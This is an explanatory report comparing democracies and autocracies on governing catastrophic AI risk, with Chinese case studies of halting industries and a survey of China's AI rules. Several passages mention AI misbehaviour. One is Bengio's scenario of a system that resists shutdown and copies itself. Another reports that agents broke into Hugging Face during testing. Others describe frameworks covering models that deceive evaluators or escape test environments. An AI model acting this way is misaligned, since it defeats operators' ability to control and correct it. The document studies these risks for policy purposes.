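# Which regime types are better placed to govern catastrophic AI risk

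## What would a government have to do well to manage catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control, through misuse, through accident, or through systems that act against their operators' intent. Misuse would include a terrorist group using an AI model to help design a pathogen. An accident could happen if a company put an AI system in charge of a continent's power grid and the system failed under conditions that nobody had tested. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) describes a loss of control in which a system acquires a goal of self-preservation, copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with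 pandemics and nuclear war, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computer science with them, publicly disagreed.

Much of the discussion about preventing an AI catastrophe focuses on governments because they can forbid, inspect and punish, which companies cannot do to one another. Some people who compare democracies with autocracies stress that a centralized state can order a halt and make companies obey. Others stress that a free press, independent scientists and whistleblowers expose dangers that rulers would rather hide, and that elections and courts push governments to change course.

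### Regime type and how researchers measure it

Regime type means how a state chooses its rulers and what constrains them. In a democracy, voters can remove their rulers in free elections, and courts, a legislature and the press limit what those rulers can do. An autocracy has no free elections that could remove its rulers, whether a party, an army, a monarch or another individual holds power.

A second distinction, between personalist and institutionalized rule, is independent of the first. Under personalist rule, one leader controls appointments, policy and the security services, and no institution can restrain that leader. Under institutionalized rule, a party, cabinet, legislature or court can restrain or remove the leader. A one-party state whose ruling party can remove its general secretary is both autocratic and institutionalized. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out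 its decisions, is separate from both distinctions. A president whom no institution can restrain may still issue orders that officials lack the means to carry out.

The largest dataset on regime type comes from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, explain that it draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts and covers over 600 attributes of democracy. Its Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1. It combines the quality of elections, and the freedoms around them, with the checks that the legislature, the courts and the law place on the executive. A simpler measure built on the same data sorts countries into four types, which Our World in Data (2026) defines in plain terms:

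- In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose either the chief executive or the legislature through multiparty elections.
- In an electoral autocracy they vote in such elections, but lack freedoms (of expression or association, say) that would make the vote meaningful.
- An electoral democracy has free and fair multiparty elections.
- A liberal democracy adds equality before the law, individual and minority rights, and a legislature and courts that constrain the executive.

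By this measure, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The scores rest on expert judgment and are uncertain enough that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

China is a closed autocracy on this scale. The United States lost its classification as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, and is now at the upper end of the electoral democracies. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the country's index score fell 24% in a year, moving it from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues found that American elections were largely unaffected, but the score for legislative constraints on the president fell by a third and freedom of expression reached its lowest level in 60 years. People usually have those two features in mind when they credit democracies with catching and correcting mistakes,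 so their decline matters more here than the size of the overall drop.

The four types also leave out many differences between governments. China, Saudi Arabia and Myanmar are all closed autocracies, but a party rules China, a monarchy rules Saudi Arabia and an army rules Myanmar. Singapore and Burundi are both electoral autocracies, but their governments differ enormously in what they can get done.

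### Five tasks

"Managing" AI risk covers several jobs that call for different strengths.

1. Detect a danger. The first people to know that a system is dangerous will probably be the developer's own staff, so a great deal depends on whether bad news can travel from a laboratory to someone with power over it. A 2026 comparison in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists courts, researchers, journalists, civil society groups and local communities among those who shape AI policy in the United States. In China, state mandates and regulatory agencies do most of that work, and the state suppresses dissent.

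2. Decide to act. Someone in authority has to accept a large and certain cost, such as a cancelled product or a lost lead, to avoid a harm that may never come. Governments also differ in whose harm they count. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports an observation by the risk analyst Chauncey Starr that autocracies and military organizations set their thresholds to preserve the regime, whereas democratic governments also weigh the risk to individuals. The paper adds that the military emphasis of recent American AI policy has moved the United States toward the autocratic way of counting.

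3. Enforce the decision. Timing dominates this task. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a single cluster of only a few can then run it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it. They have little hope of finding every copy of a finished model. The paper concludes that successful governance most likely means preventing the training of catastrophically dangerous systems, and it includes among these any system that someone could modify to do catastrophic harm, or that could substantially help to build one.

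4. Correct mistakes. A rule can be too weak, or aim at the wrong thing, and it can also be too harsh. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments frightened of misuse might turn to intense surveillance and reserve AI for a trusted minority, and that this could entrench a totalitarian regime which AI then keeps in power. A state that cannot revise its own safety measures may therefore exchange one catastrophe for another.

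5. Make promises that others believe. A country that halts alone may hand the lead to a rival, so restraint by one state often depends on restraint by another. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a common argument against trusting China here: Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can disregard their own rules, so the rules mean nothing. Carnegie grants that this is rooted in an aspect of reality, but counts it among the traps that international commentary on China's AI rules falls into.

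The same institution can help a government with one task and hurt it with another. Veto players are the people or bodies whose consent a government needs to change policy. A leader who faces none can stop a training run overnight, but a promise to keep it stopped is doubtful because the leader can restart it just as quickly. Press censorship spares a government embarrassment while it enforces an unpopular rule, but also deprives it of reports that the rule is failing.

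Strength at one task also cannot simply make up for weakness at another. The first three tasks depend on one another. A police force that could close every data center in the country is useless if nobody tells the leadership which one to close, and so is a front-page exposé if the legislature then spends three years on a bill. An average across the tasks would hide such a weakness, even though a regime's performance on its weakest task may matter more than its typical performance.

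### Stasavage's argument

David Stasavage's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020), written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, argues that democracies and autocracies fail in different ways, and does not conclude that either is better. In an autocracy with high state capacity, centralized power allows the government to act decisively, without having to show that its orders are lawful or risk a court challenge. But the same control allows it to conceal or ignore an emergency, because public pressure to respond is weaker. In a democracy, information circulates too freely for leaders to keep the public in the dark, but power is divided, so the response can be slow and perhaps ineffective. An autocracy with little capacity can hide the problem but can do nothing durable about it.

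Stasavage traces this pattern back a thousand years, mostly through famines, which premodern rulers understood better than disease. In 1012 drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze valley. Emperor Zhenzong of the Song dynasty had learned of a drought-resistant, quick-ripening rice from Champa (in modern central Vietnam), which farmers in Fujian province had grown for several decades. He sent thirty thousand bushels of seed to the stricken areas, along with officials to teach farmers how to grow it, and this greatly relieved the famine. By contrast, when drought and locusts struck the provinces of Huainan and Henan in 862, the Tang emperor Yizong kept requisitioning food from both to supply his armies in the south. Stasavage sees the same indifference in the two largest famines of the twentieth century, during Soviet collectivization and China's Great Leap Forward, when both states knew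 about the famines their own policies had created and did nothing.

England in 1315 is his opposite case. King Edward II had to govern with an active parliament, though England was not a democracy in the modern sense. When cold and rain destroyed harvests across Western Europe, he could not ignore the famine, and he tried to restrict prices and limit grain exports. But he had only a few dozen officials under his direct command, barons and localities could set their own policies, and the grain merchants seem to have done largely as they pleased. The record on epidemics is similar. Chinese central governments imposed travel bans against disease as early as 1187, while English quarantine rules appeared only under Henry VIII and were mostly local.

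China in 1012 had an emperor and a bureaucracy, while England in 1315 had a parliament and almost no bureaucracy. Stasavage acknowledges England's lack of officials, but we cannot tell from this comparison how much of Edward's failure came from that lack and how much from shared power. Comparing the two Chinese famines is more informative. They happened under broadly similar systems of rule, yet one emperor sent seed and the other took grain, so centralization made a rescue possible but not likely.

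An AI emergency would also differ from most of those in his paper, which came from abroad or from the weather, because it would come from an industry that the government wants to succeed. In that respect it resembles the Great Leap Forward more than a drought. Hungry people know that they are hungry, but a dangerous AI capability may be visible only to a few dozen engineers. Openness helps less in that case unless those engineers feel free to talk.

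Stasavage asks how a democracy could act faster and first considers emergency powers. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for a single matter and a limited time, and this worked as intended for three centuries, according to the most thorough recent account. Weimar Germany's Article 48, which allowed the president to rule by decree, became routine during the economic crisis and then gave Hitler a constitutional path to dictatorship. Leaving decisions to local authorities is safer for liberty but may not work. Towns and provinces of the Dutch Republic could refuse to pay for warships, and the Estates General approved only in January 1654 a fleet that might have averted defeat by the English in the summer of 1653.

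He prefers that governments build capacity for prevention in advance and keep emergency powers narrow, as Taiwan and South Korea did after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. Elections make this difficult. Studies of American voters find that they reward incumbents for disaster relief, but find no evidence that they reward spending on prevention. In 1976 President Gerald Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the entire population against a new influenza. The strain turned out far milder than feared, and critics on the left and the right attacked him for the campaign. A president who halted an AI training run would face the same criticism even if the halt had saved millions of lives, because nobody could show that it had prevented a catastrophe.

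### The case for each side

Bengio, writing in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives two reasons to favor democracies. The first is that dictators, though they might act more swiftly, trust their own interpretation of events and have no one to check it, so they make bad decisions with unwarranted confidence. He compares them to a machine-learning system trained by maximum likelihood, which settles on the single explanation that best fits the data. He likens democratic decision-making to Bayesian inference, in which every plausible explanation keeps some weight in the final answer. The second reason is that an authoritarian regime is likely to care more about its own power than about harm to its population or to humanity, and so to take risks that others would not.

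This argument is based on institutional design. Bengio does not compare past decisions by the two kinds of government. The Bayesian picture describes how a legislature ought to deliberate, but a real one may well drop an inconvenient hypothesis, especially when a large industry dislikes it.

He also cautions against trusting democracies blindly. He warns that all of humanity could be in danger if one democratic country controlled the most advanced AI and a political upheaval crippled its democracy. The American scores for 2025 make this warning more pressing than when he wrote it. To reduce the danger, he proposes that a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies develop defenses against rogue AI under multilateral rules.

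The case for centralized states rests on capacity and motive, and different people argue each. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn* holds that the Chinese government, because it does not have to compromise, can settle its internal differences and regulate AI more swiftly and more secretly than the United States can. The physicist Max Tegmark is the main advocate of the argument about motive. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024), he argues that even if the United States did not exist, Beijing would have reason not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most tasks, because the Communist Party wants to stay in control. He recounts that Elon Musk told Chinese officials that a superintelligence, not the party, would end up running the country. Tegmark says some of them had not thought of this, and China issued rules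 on generative AI within a month. The timing alone does not show that the conversation had any effect.

Together, the two halves make a serious argument that rulers who stand to lose everything to a machine they cannot control would have both the motive and the power to stop anyone from building it. Tegmark argues only that they have the motive, however, and there are several reasons to doubt that it would be enough.

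- Rivalry could override it. In *The Hopium Wars*, also from 2024, Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. Yet he also writes that a Western attempt to win would virtually guarantee that China joins in.
- Restraint is cheap for a country that is behind. A participant in the forum thread *What are the arguments that support China building AGI* suspects that Beijing would talk of leading the world into an AGI-filled future if it were closer to building one.
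- *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because threats do not work on software agents and neither does loyalty. The same states often rest their legitimacy on economic growth, which draws them into the race anyway.

Fear of losing power gives a regime reason to restrain AI systems that threaten it, but much less reason to restrain a model that might help a stranger abroad build a weapon. Starr's observation about thresholds suggests that an autocracy would treat the two dangers differently.

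### Two cases and no catastrophe

Only the United States and China have large frontier AI sectors, so any direct comparison of regime types has one country on each side and cannot control for the many other differences between them. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* emphasizes one such difference, the American advantage in computing power, which largely determines the quality of the biggest models. If Chinese companies train fewer very large models, a shortage of chips would explain it just as well as government restraint. If Chinese researchers publish less on safety, the cause might be censorship or a later start.

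Neither China nor the United States is typical of its regime type. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) recalls the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles innovation, while one who loosens it risks losing the throne. China's leaders adapted and escaped the dilemma. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part II* likewise contrasts China, which turned digital technology into a tool of regulation, with weaker states that the same technology threw into crisis. If China managed AI well, we could therefore infer little about how Russia or Saudi Arabia would do. Stasavage considers the dispersal of power in American government unusual even among democracies, and the country's regime classification changed in the middle of the period that matters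 most.

No AI catastrophe has yet tested either government, so the available evidence consists of rules, smaller incidents, and the record of other technologies and disasters, where many more countries faced the same hazard. Those older cases can show whether a mechanism such as concealment or delay is real, though none involved a technology that could act against its operators. The incident data are also skewed, because how a government handles the first of the five tasks affects the data on the other four. A country with a censored press produces fewer reports of accidents, so a simple count of known incidents would make whichever government hides them best look safer than it is.

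## Can a centralized state halt or redirect a technology sector?

China is the easiest place to test whether a centralized state can order an industry to stop, because Beijing has done so several times outside AI. Since 2011 the government has frozen approvals for nuclear plants, slowed high-speed trains, blocked what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, closed most of the private tutoring industry and banned cryptocurrency mining. Companies responded within days or months in all five cases. However, many Bitcoin miners and tutors carried on in secret, and the government lifted the restrictions on nuclear plants and fast trains because it wanted both.

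### Nuclear plants and high-speed trains

China's cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered an inspection of all existing ones on March 16, 2011, five days after the earthquake that set off the Fukushima nuclear accident, according to Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011). Democracies can also act this quickly. Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline the same week.

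The freeze stopped projects that had not yet begun but spared nearly all those that already had money invested in them. It halted work on four approved units that were due to start construction that year, but World Nuclear News' *China to develop coastal nuclear power plants* notes that construction continued on 25 others and that the operating reactors kept running.

Within those limits, the government did restrain the nuclear industry. New approvals had to wait for a national safety plan, and the nuclear safety regulator submitted a draft by the end of 2011, along with an inspection report that found no major violations. On February 8, 2012, the State Council sent both documents back for changes, a decision that Harvard's Belfer Center called surprising. Supporters of the industry pushed back, and the journalist Feng Jie described many prominent figures speaking in favor of nuclear power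 during the parliamentary session that March. *China responds to Fukushima* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the wait for approval of the report and the plan at 15 months. The freeze lasted 19 months, ending in October 2012.

The pause also changed what China built. Before Fukushima, some energy officials had talked of as many as 40 projects between 2011 and 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied for plants. Lan (2012), in *China to resume construction of nuclear plants*, reported that the government would start only a small number by 2015, all of them on the coast. According to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*, new plants also had to meet the stricter safety standards of "Generation III" reactors. Developers could not easily evade these limits because reactors take years to build and are impossible to hide.

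On July 23, 2011, two trains collided near the Chinese city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring nearly 200. Eighteen days later, the State Council lowered train speeds, suspended approvals of new lines and ordered a fresh safety review of approved lines not yet under construction, according to China Daily's *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* (2011). Trains designed for 350 km/h slowed to 300, and those designed for 250 slowed to 200. The Associated Press (2011) reported that China also halted some bullet train manufacturing.

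The crash was not the only reason for the slowdown. China Briefing's *After Wenzhou Train Wreck, China to Implement Universal Slowdown* mentions that the railways minister had promoted a slowdown since his appointment in February, and some speeds had already come down in April. The slowdown was also a doubtful remedy, because the official investigation blamed badly designed signaling equipment, which a lower top speed does not repair. The ministry could change a speed limit in a few weeks, and passengers could see the change.

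The cap lasted six years, until trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 km/h in September 2017 and China regained the world speed title (Bach, 2017, *China Just Relaunched the World's Fastest Train*). The increase was not necessarily reckless, since the manufacturer had designed the new trains with speeds of up to 400 km/h in mind, according to Railway Gazette. But the leadership had never meant to give up fast trains or nuclear power.

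### Ant Group and the tutoring companies

Politics and finance mattered more than physical safety in the next two cases. On November 3, 2020, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing of Ant Group, a payments and lending company, two days before trading was due to begin there and in Hong Kong. Ant had expected to raise more than $34 billion. Ten days earlier, its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized China's financial regulators in a public speech. The regulators also had a legitimate reason to intervene, because Ant arranged a very large volume of consumer loans while banks carried most of the risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much the speech and the lending risk each influenced the decision. The order took full effect because a company cannot list its shares in secret. Ant had to restructure under financial supervision, and regulators ended the case in 2023 with a fine of about 7 billion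 yuan.

In July 2021, China's party leadership and State Council ordered companies that taught school subjects to children to become non-profit, barred them from raising money on stock markets, and forbade lessons on weekends and holidays. The stated aim was to reduce pupils' workload and parents' costs. By early 2022, the Ministry of Education reported that the number of tutoring centers had fallen from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people.

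However, the ministry's count covered only registered centers, so it missed lessons given elsewhere. Pupils still faced the same university entrance examination, and many parents hired tutors to come to their homes, often at higher prices than before. By 2024 the order remained in force, but enforcement had visibly softened as the government worried about jobs.

Both cases were part of a wider crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, which cost them more than $1 trillion in market value, according to *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More…*, a Project Syndicate interview with a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation. The crackdown is also the best evidence that Beijing can redirect a sector as well as stop it. *High Wire* (Zhang, 2024) describes investors moving from consumer internet businesses to the "hardcore technologies" that China needs to overtake the United States in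 innovation. State subsidies and American export controls also encouraged this move, so we cannot credit the crackdown with the whole shift. In the interview, Zhang saw few if any benefits from the crackdown, and thought that it had entrenched the dominant companies and badly damaged investors' confidence.

### The ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the best measured of the five cases. Miners run specialized computers that compete to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner earns new coins. The combined guessing speed of all the machines is the network's hashrate, measured in exahashes (billions of billions of guesses) per second. Researchers can estimate the hashrate from how quickly the network solves its puzzles, but locating the machines is much harder.

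Beijing acted against cryptocurrency mining in May and June 2021. A participant in high-level government meetings told Fortune (2021) that officials had traced rising demand for coal in some regions to crypto miners' electricity use. To meet the demand, coal producers had reopened idle pits without permission, and deadly accidents had increased.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group at the University of Cambridge, tracked China's monthly share of the world's bitcoin hashrate. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) showed that this share had already fallen before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. It was 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September.

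Both the zero and the sudden recovery are somewhat misleading. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* explains that the series relies on the internet addresses of miners who connect to a few large "pools", which combine many miners' work and share out the rewards. These pools covered only about a third of the network, and miners can fake their location by routing traffic through another country. The researchers doubted that anyone could find or build enough hidden sites in a month to account for the recovery. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) offers a likelier explanation, that many miners never stopped but hid behind foreign addresses during the first shock, then stopped hiding when they felt safer.

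The ban still had a real effect. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs 2021) reported that the whole network's hashrate fell 38% in June 2021, and faked addresses cannot affect that number. So an enormous number of Chinese machines did shut down within weeks, but the ban could not keep them all offline. China's share in January 2022 was 21.1%, slightly lower than in September, but the network had grown, and the Chinese part of it had risen from about 30 exahashes per second to about 40.

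The Cambridge map ends there, but Luxor, a company that sells equipment and services to miners and publishes the Hashrate Index, has more recent estimates. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, puts China at 12.2% of the world total, third behind the United States and Russia. The two sources use different methods, so it is risky to combine their figures into one trend. Both roughly suggest, however, that China is much less dominant in mining than it was but still has more than a tenth of the world total despite the government's 2021 ban. Philpot attributes some of the past year's decline to enforcement in the western region of Xinjiang, where Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) had reported rumors of police raids. Low Bitcoin prices were also driving miners out of business almost everywhere.

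China has kept its ban on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2026, eight government departments issued a new circular on virtual currencies with the State Council's approval (Conventus Law, *China*). It directs the national planning agency and the provinces to keep closing existing mines and to restrict sales services for mining machines, according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* (2026). Some mines evidently remained nearly five years after the ban.

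Much of the lost mining moved abroad. Mining in the United States grew from 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 to almost 43 in August, and Kazakhstan's share of the world total more than doubled between April and August. By the end of the year, the global network was almost back to its former size. This hardly mattered if the aim was to reduce coal use in China, but a government trying to stop a technology that endangered the whole world would gain very little if the activity moved abroad in the same way.

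### How Beijing makes companies comply

The party's power over industry begins with its control of careers. It appoints and promotes local officials and the heads of state-owned companies, and it can investigate, dismiss and imprison them. Xiao Yi, the party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, led a delegation to Germany in 2017 and helped arrange a "supercomputing" center with a mining company, Genesis Mining (TechNode, 2021). The party expelled him in November 2021, a few months after the ban. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reported that he was sentenced to life in prison. He had also taken more than 125 million yuan in bribes, so mining was not the only reason for the sentence, but other city leaders very likely noticed that the court had listed it among his crimes.

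Private executives depend on the party for most of what they need to do business, though not for their jobs. Regulators issue and withdraw licences, state-owned banks provide much of the credit, and state-owned companies run the power grid. The September 2021 order against cryptocurrency mining used several of these powers. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) reports that the order barred power companies from supplying miners, cut off financial support for new projects, and made preventing such projects part of how the central government grades local officials. Executives can also face personal pressure. After regulators stopped the Ant listing, Jack Ma disappeared from public view for about three months.

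Chinese authorities often apply these levers through campaigns, in which the leadership names one priority, several agencies suspend their usual work to pursue it together, and officials compete to report results. Ordinarily, each agency enforces its own rules with a small staff that has many other duties. During the mining campaign, Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021) noted that one region had opened a platform for the public to report miners. In 2022 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization told every data center operator in the city to search its premises for mining and sign a pledge not to take part in it. Operators that broke the pledge would face higher electricity prices and a bad credit record.

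A campaign can overcome the resistance of local interests for a while, because no official wants to lag behind. But it is exhausting, and officials must eventually return to their other duties. Anyone who has hidden well can wait until they do.

### Why orders weaken on the way down

Political scientists who study China have long doubted that officials carry out Beijing's orders as intended. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg set out the classic account, known as "fragmented authoritarianism", in *Policy Making in China* (1988), which draws on decisions about energy projects. Authority is concentrated at the very top, but below that level it is split among ministries and provinces. A ministry and a province hold the same rank, so neither can command the other, and each can obstruct what the other wants. Many officials therefore act as veto players in practice, even without free elections.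 Policy emerges from bargaining, and unless the top leaders step in personally, an order may lose much of its force as it passes from one office to the next.

Mining followed this pattern for years. While Beijing discouraged it, some local governments courted miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity, because the mines brought jobs and raised the growth figures on which officials' promotions depended. Fuzhou was to provide land, resources and political support for its project, according to The Block (2021). The label "supercomputing" also helped, since national policy encouraged digital industry. The order of September 2021 forbade people to promote mining in the name of the digital economy, which suggests that Fuzhou was not the only place to do so. State-owned entities mined too, and Ouyang (2021), in *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, reported that they were among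 the main targets of the next round of enforcement.

Poor information also makes enforcement harder. Beijing mostly learns what happens in a county from the county's own officials, who have little reason to report how much of a banned activity continues when they profit from it.

Zhang's book also covers the opposite failure, in which officials do too much. Her "dynamic pyramid model" has three features, which are hierarchy, volatility and fragility. The top leadership sits above the regulators, who sit above the companies. Regulators look to the leaders for signals. As long as the leaders seem to favor growth, a regulator who gets in the way of a successful company takes a personal risk, so enforcement stays lax and problems accumulate. Once the leaders show displeasure, leniency becomes the personal risk. Every agency wants to prove its loyalty, several act at the same time, and together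 they go further than the leaders may have intended. Markets fall, investors leave, and the leadership signals the agencies to ease off.

This fits Ant well, because regulators let the company grow for years and then halted its IPO two days before the listing. It fits nuclear power less well, because the State Council kept its freeze in place for 19 months despite pressure from a powerful industry and lifted it on stricter terms. Nuclear power already had a specialized regulator and international safety standards, which may explain the steadier policy.

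The lax phase of regulation is the dangerous one for a catastrophic risk, because strict rules do little good after an irreversible accident. With a financial bubble, a government that overreacts can repair some of the damage afterward. In both safety cases, Beijing acted after an accident had happened. It froze nuclear approvals after a disaster in Japan and imposed its general slowdown on trains after 40 people had died, so neither case shows whether it would stop a valuable technology based on a forecast alone.

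### What separates the halts that held

A halt can fail because people disobey it or because the government lifts it too soon. The five cases differ on both counts.

| Case | Could operators hide it? | Who had to obey | Local interest in continuing | Did leaders want the technology? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear approvals | No | A few state companies | Strong | Yes | Obeyed, lifted after 19 months |
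| Train speeds | No | One ministry | Some | Yes | Obeyed, lifted after six years |
| Ant listing | No | One company | Some | Yes, under tighter control | Obeyed |
| Tutoring | Yes, in private homes | About 124,000 centers | Jobs | No | Most centers closed, private lessons continued |
| Bitcoin mining | Yes, at small sites | Many scattered operators | Strong where power was cheap | No | Sharp fall, partial covert return |

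Compliance depended on how easily the authorities could see the activity and how many people had to comply. The two vary together across the cases, so we cannot separate their effects, but they plausibly reinforce each other. The authorities can watch one ministry or a handful of state companies every day, but not every apartment or every shed with its own generator. According to the Cambridge research, covert cryptocurrency miners took advantage of this by using small, scattered sites and electricity from outside the public grid.

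Local revenue mattered less than one might expect. Seven inland provinces applied for nuclear plants, but none got to build one during the period the order covered. Local officials can evade an instruction from Beijing only if they can conceal the activity or plausibly call it something else.

How long a halt lasted depended mainly on what the leadership wanted. It regarded cryptocurrency mining as a waste of electricity, and the ban is still in force. The freeze on nuclear approvals was always going to end, because the leadership considered nuclear power indispensable even at the time. This evidence is also biased, because all five halts are ones that Beijing chose to order. It includes no case in which officials saw a danger but decided that the industry was too valuable to halt.

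### Large AI training runs

Training a frontier model is easier for a state to detect than cryptocurrency mining. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can spread them over dozens of small sites, but the chips in a large training run must exchange data constantly, which at present favors housing them in one large, conspicuous building.

The authorities might have more trouble telling what goes on inside a data center. Philpot describes cryptocurrency mining companies that keep their land and power connections and switch the site to AI work. A data center that trains a new model can look the same from the road as one that runs an existing model. Shanghai resorted to self-inspection and signed pledges, which shows that telling how a site was used was difficult even with mining. To enforce a halt on training, inspectors would need access to the operators' records or machines.

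Central control is also easier because only a few Chinese firms have enough advanced chips to try to build frontier AI, and all of them depend on the state for licences and electricity. Cities compete for data centers, as Fuzhou did, but the nuclear case suggests that local supporters can do little against a firm central order when a facility is too large to hide.

The obstacle to halting advanced AI is that the leadership wants it. Advanced AI is one of the hard technologies that, according to Zhang, the crackdown steered investment toward, so an order to stop it would resemble the nuclear freeze much more than the mining ban. Companies would probably obey a pause, but Beijing would probably exempt projects already under way and lift the pause once it had a safety plan or feared falling behind. The pause could still be valuable if engineers used the time to make the next models safer. Whether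 Beijing has tried to pause frontier AI is a separate question from whether it could.

All of this applies only before a model is released. Once a company publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The closest precedent is then cryptocurrency mining, but copies of a model are harder to find because storing a file requires no dedicated building or power supply.

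## Has China used its power over industry to restrain frontier AI?

China has used its power over AI companies mainly to control what their products tell the public, when those products launch and who owns the technology behind them. Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered any company to stop or slow the training of a frontier model because the model was dangerous. A secret order is possible, but nearly all the binding rules apply only once a company offers a product to the public or sends technology abroad.

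| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | When it applies | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI (2023) | Binding | A company offers a service to the public in mainland China | None, though regulators can inspect training data |
| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | Government policy | A company develops agents | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Developers choose to follow it | None, but it recommends safety checks during training |
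| Mandatory standard for agent safety | Still a draft when last reported, in September | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Export registration (October 2026) | Binding but temporary | Listed technology goes abroad | None |
| New entries in the export-control catalogue | Proposed | Listed technology goes abroad | None |

### Rules that start with a public service

The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, are the most important binding rules. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that a company's obligations depend on whether it provides a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to complete a security assessment and file details with the regulator before launch. After launch, it must police content, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also examine the model's algorithms, its training data and the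 labels people attached to that data.

These duties don't apply to a company that trains a model and keeps it in-house. This is a serious gap because a model can do harm before anybody sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were being tested. If the same thing happened in a Chinese laboratory, regulators might never have reviewed the model.

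The reviews also concentrate on political and social harm. Kyle Chan, in *China is scared of AI*, writes that most new public-facing models must pass a battery of tests before release. He says Chinese policymakers worry about deepfakes of political leaders, the "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence on chatbots, and anything that might set off a mass movement. But no law requires companies to test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times. A model could therefore pass the reviews even if it would be useful to a terrorist group.

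Companies do take the binding rules seriously. In 2023 they held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished the Interim Measures, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* recounts. They released several major products once the rules took effect. The delay is the closest China has come to an AI pause, but it applied only to launches, and companies could keep training during it. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, writes in the newspaper Al Bayan (2026) that some companies responded similarly to new rules on companion chatbots, removing their companion agents from app stores altogether to be sure of complying.

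### The 2025 university entrance exam

A smaller episode shows how quickly rival companies can act together. More than 13 million students registered for China's national university entrance exam in June 2025. Bloomberg reported that during exam hours, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot disabled photo recognition in their chatbots so that students couldn't use it to cheat. Users who asked why were told this was to keep the exam fair. No government order is publicly known, so officials may have asked privately, or the companies may have guessed what officials wanted.

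In either case, competitors turned off a popular feature at the same time, and none kept it on to win customers. A voluntary agreement among American companies would be harder to arrange and might raise questions under competition law. But the exam was a very easy test of coordinated control, because it involved only a few large companies, anyone with a phone could check whether they had complied, and the feature came back within days. Pausing a training run would cost a company far more and would be harder for outsiders to verify.

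### What the guidance covers

Chinese officials have written about the more extreme dangers, but mostly in documents that do not bind companies. CNA traces the official language to the first AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

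Framework 3.0, from September 2026, covers systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. Unlike the Interim Measures, it also asks developers to validate safety during training. However, Zhao points out that it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to observe a training run. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Companies may therefore have reason to follow it even though it is voluntary, since they could need the same regulators' approval for their next product.

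The government has gone further on agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behavior, and users should keep the final decision. The policy does not require developers to stop work when an agent reaches a certain level of ability.

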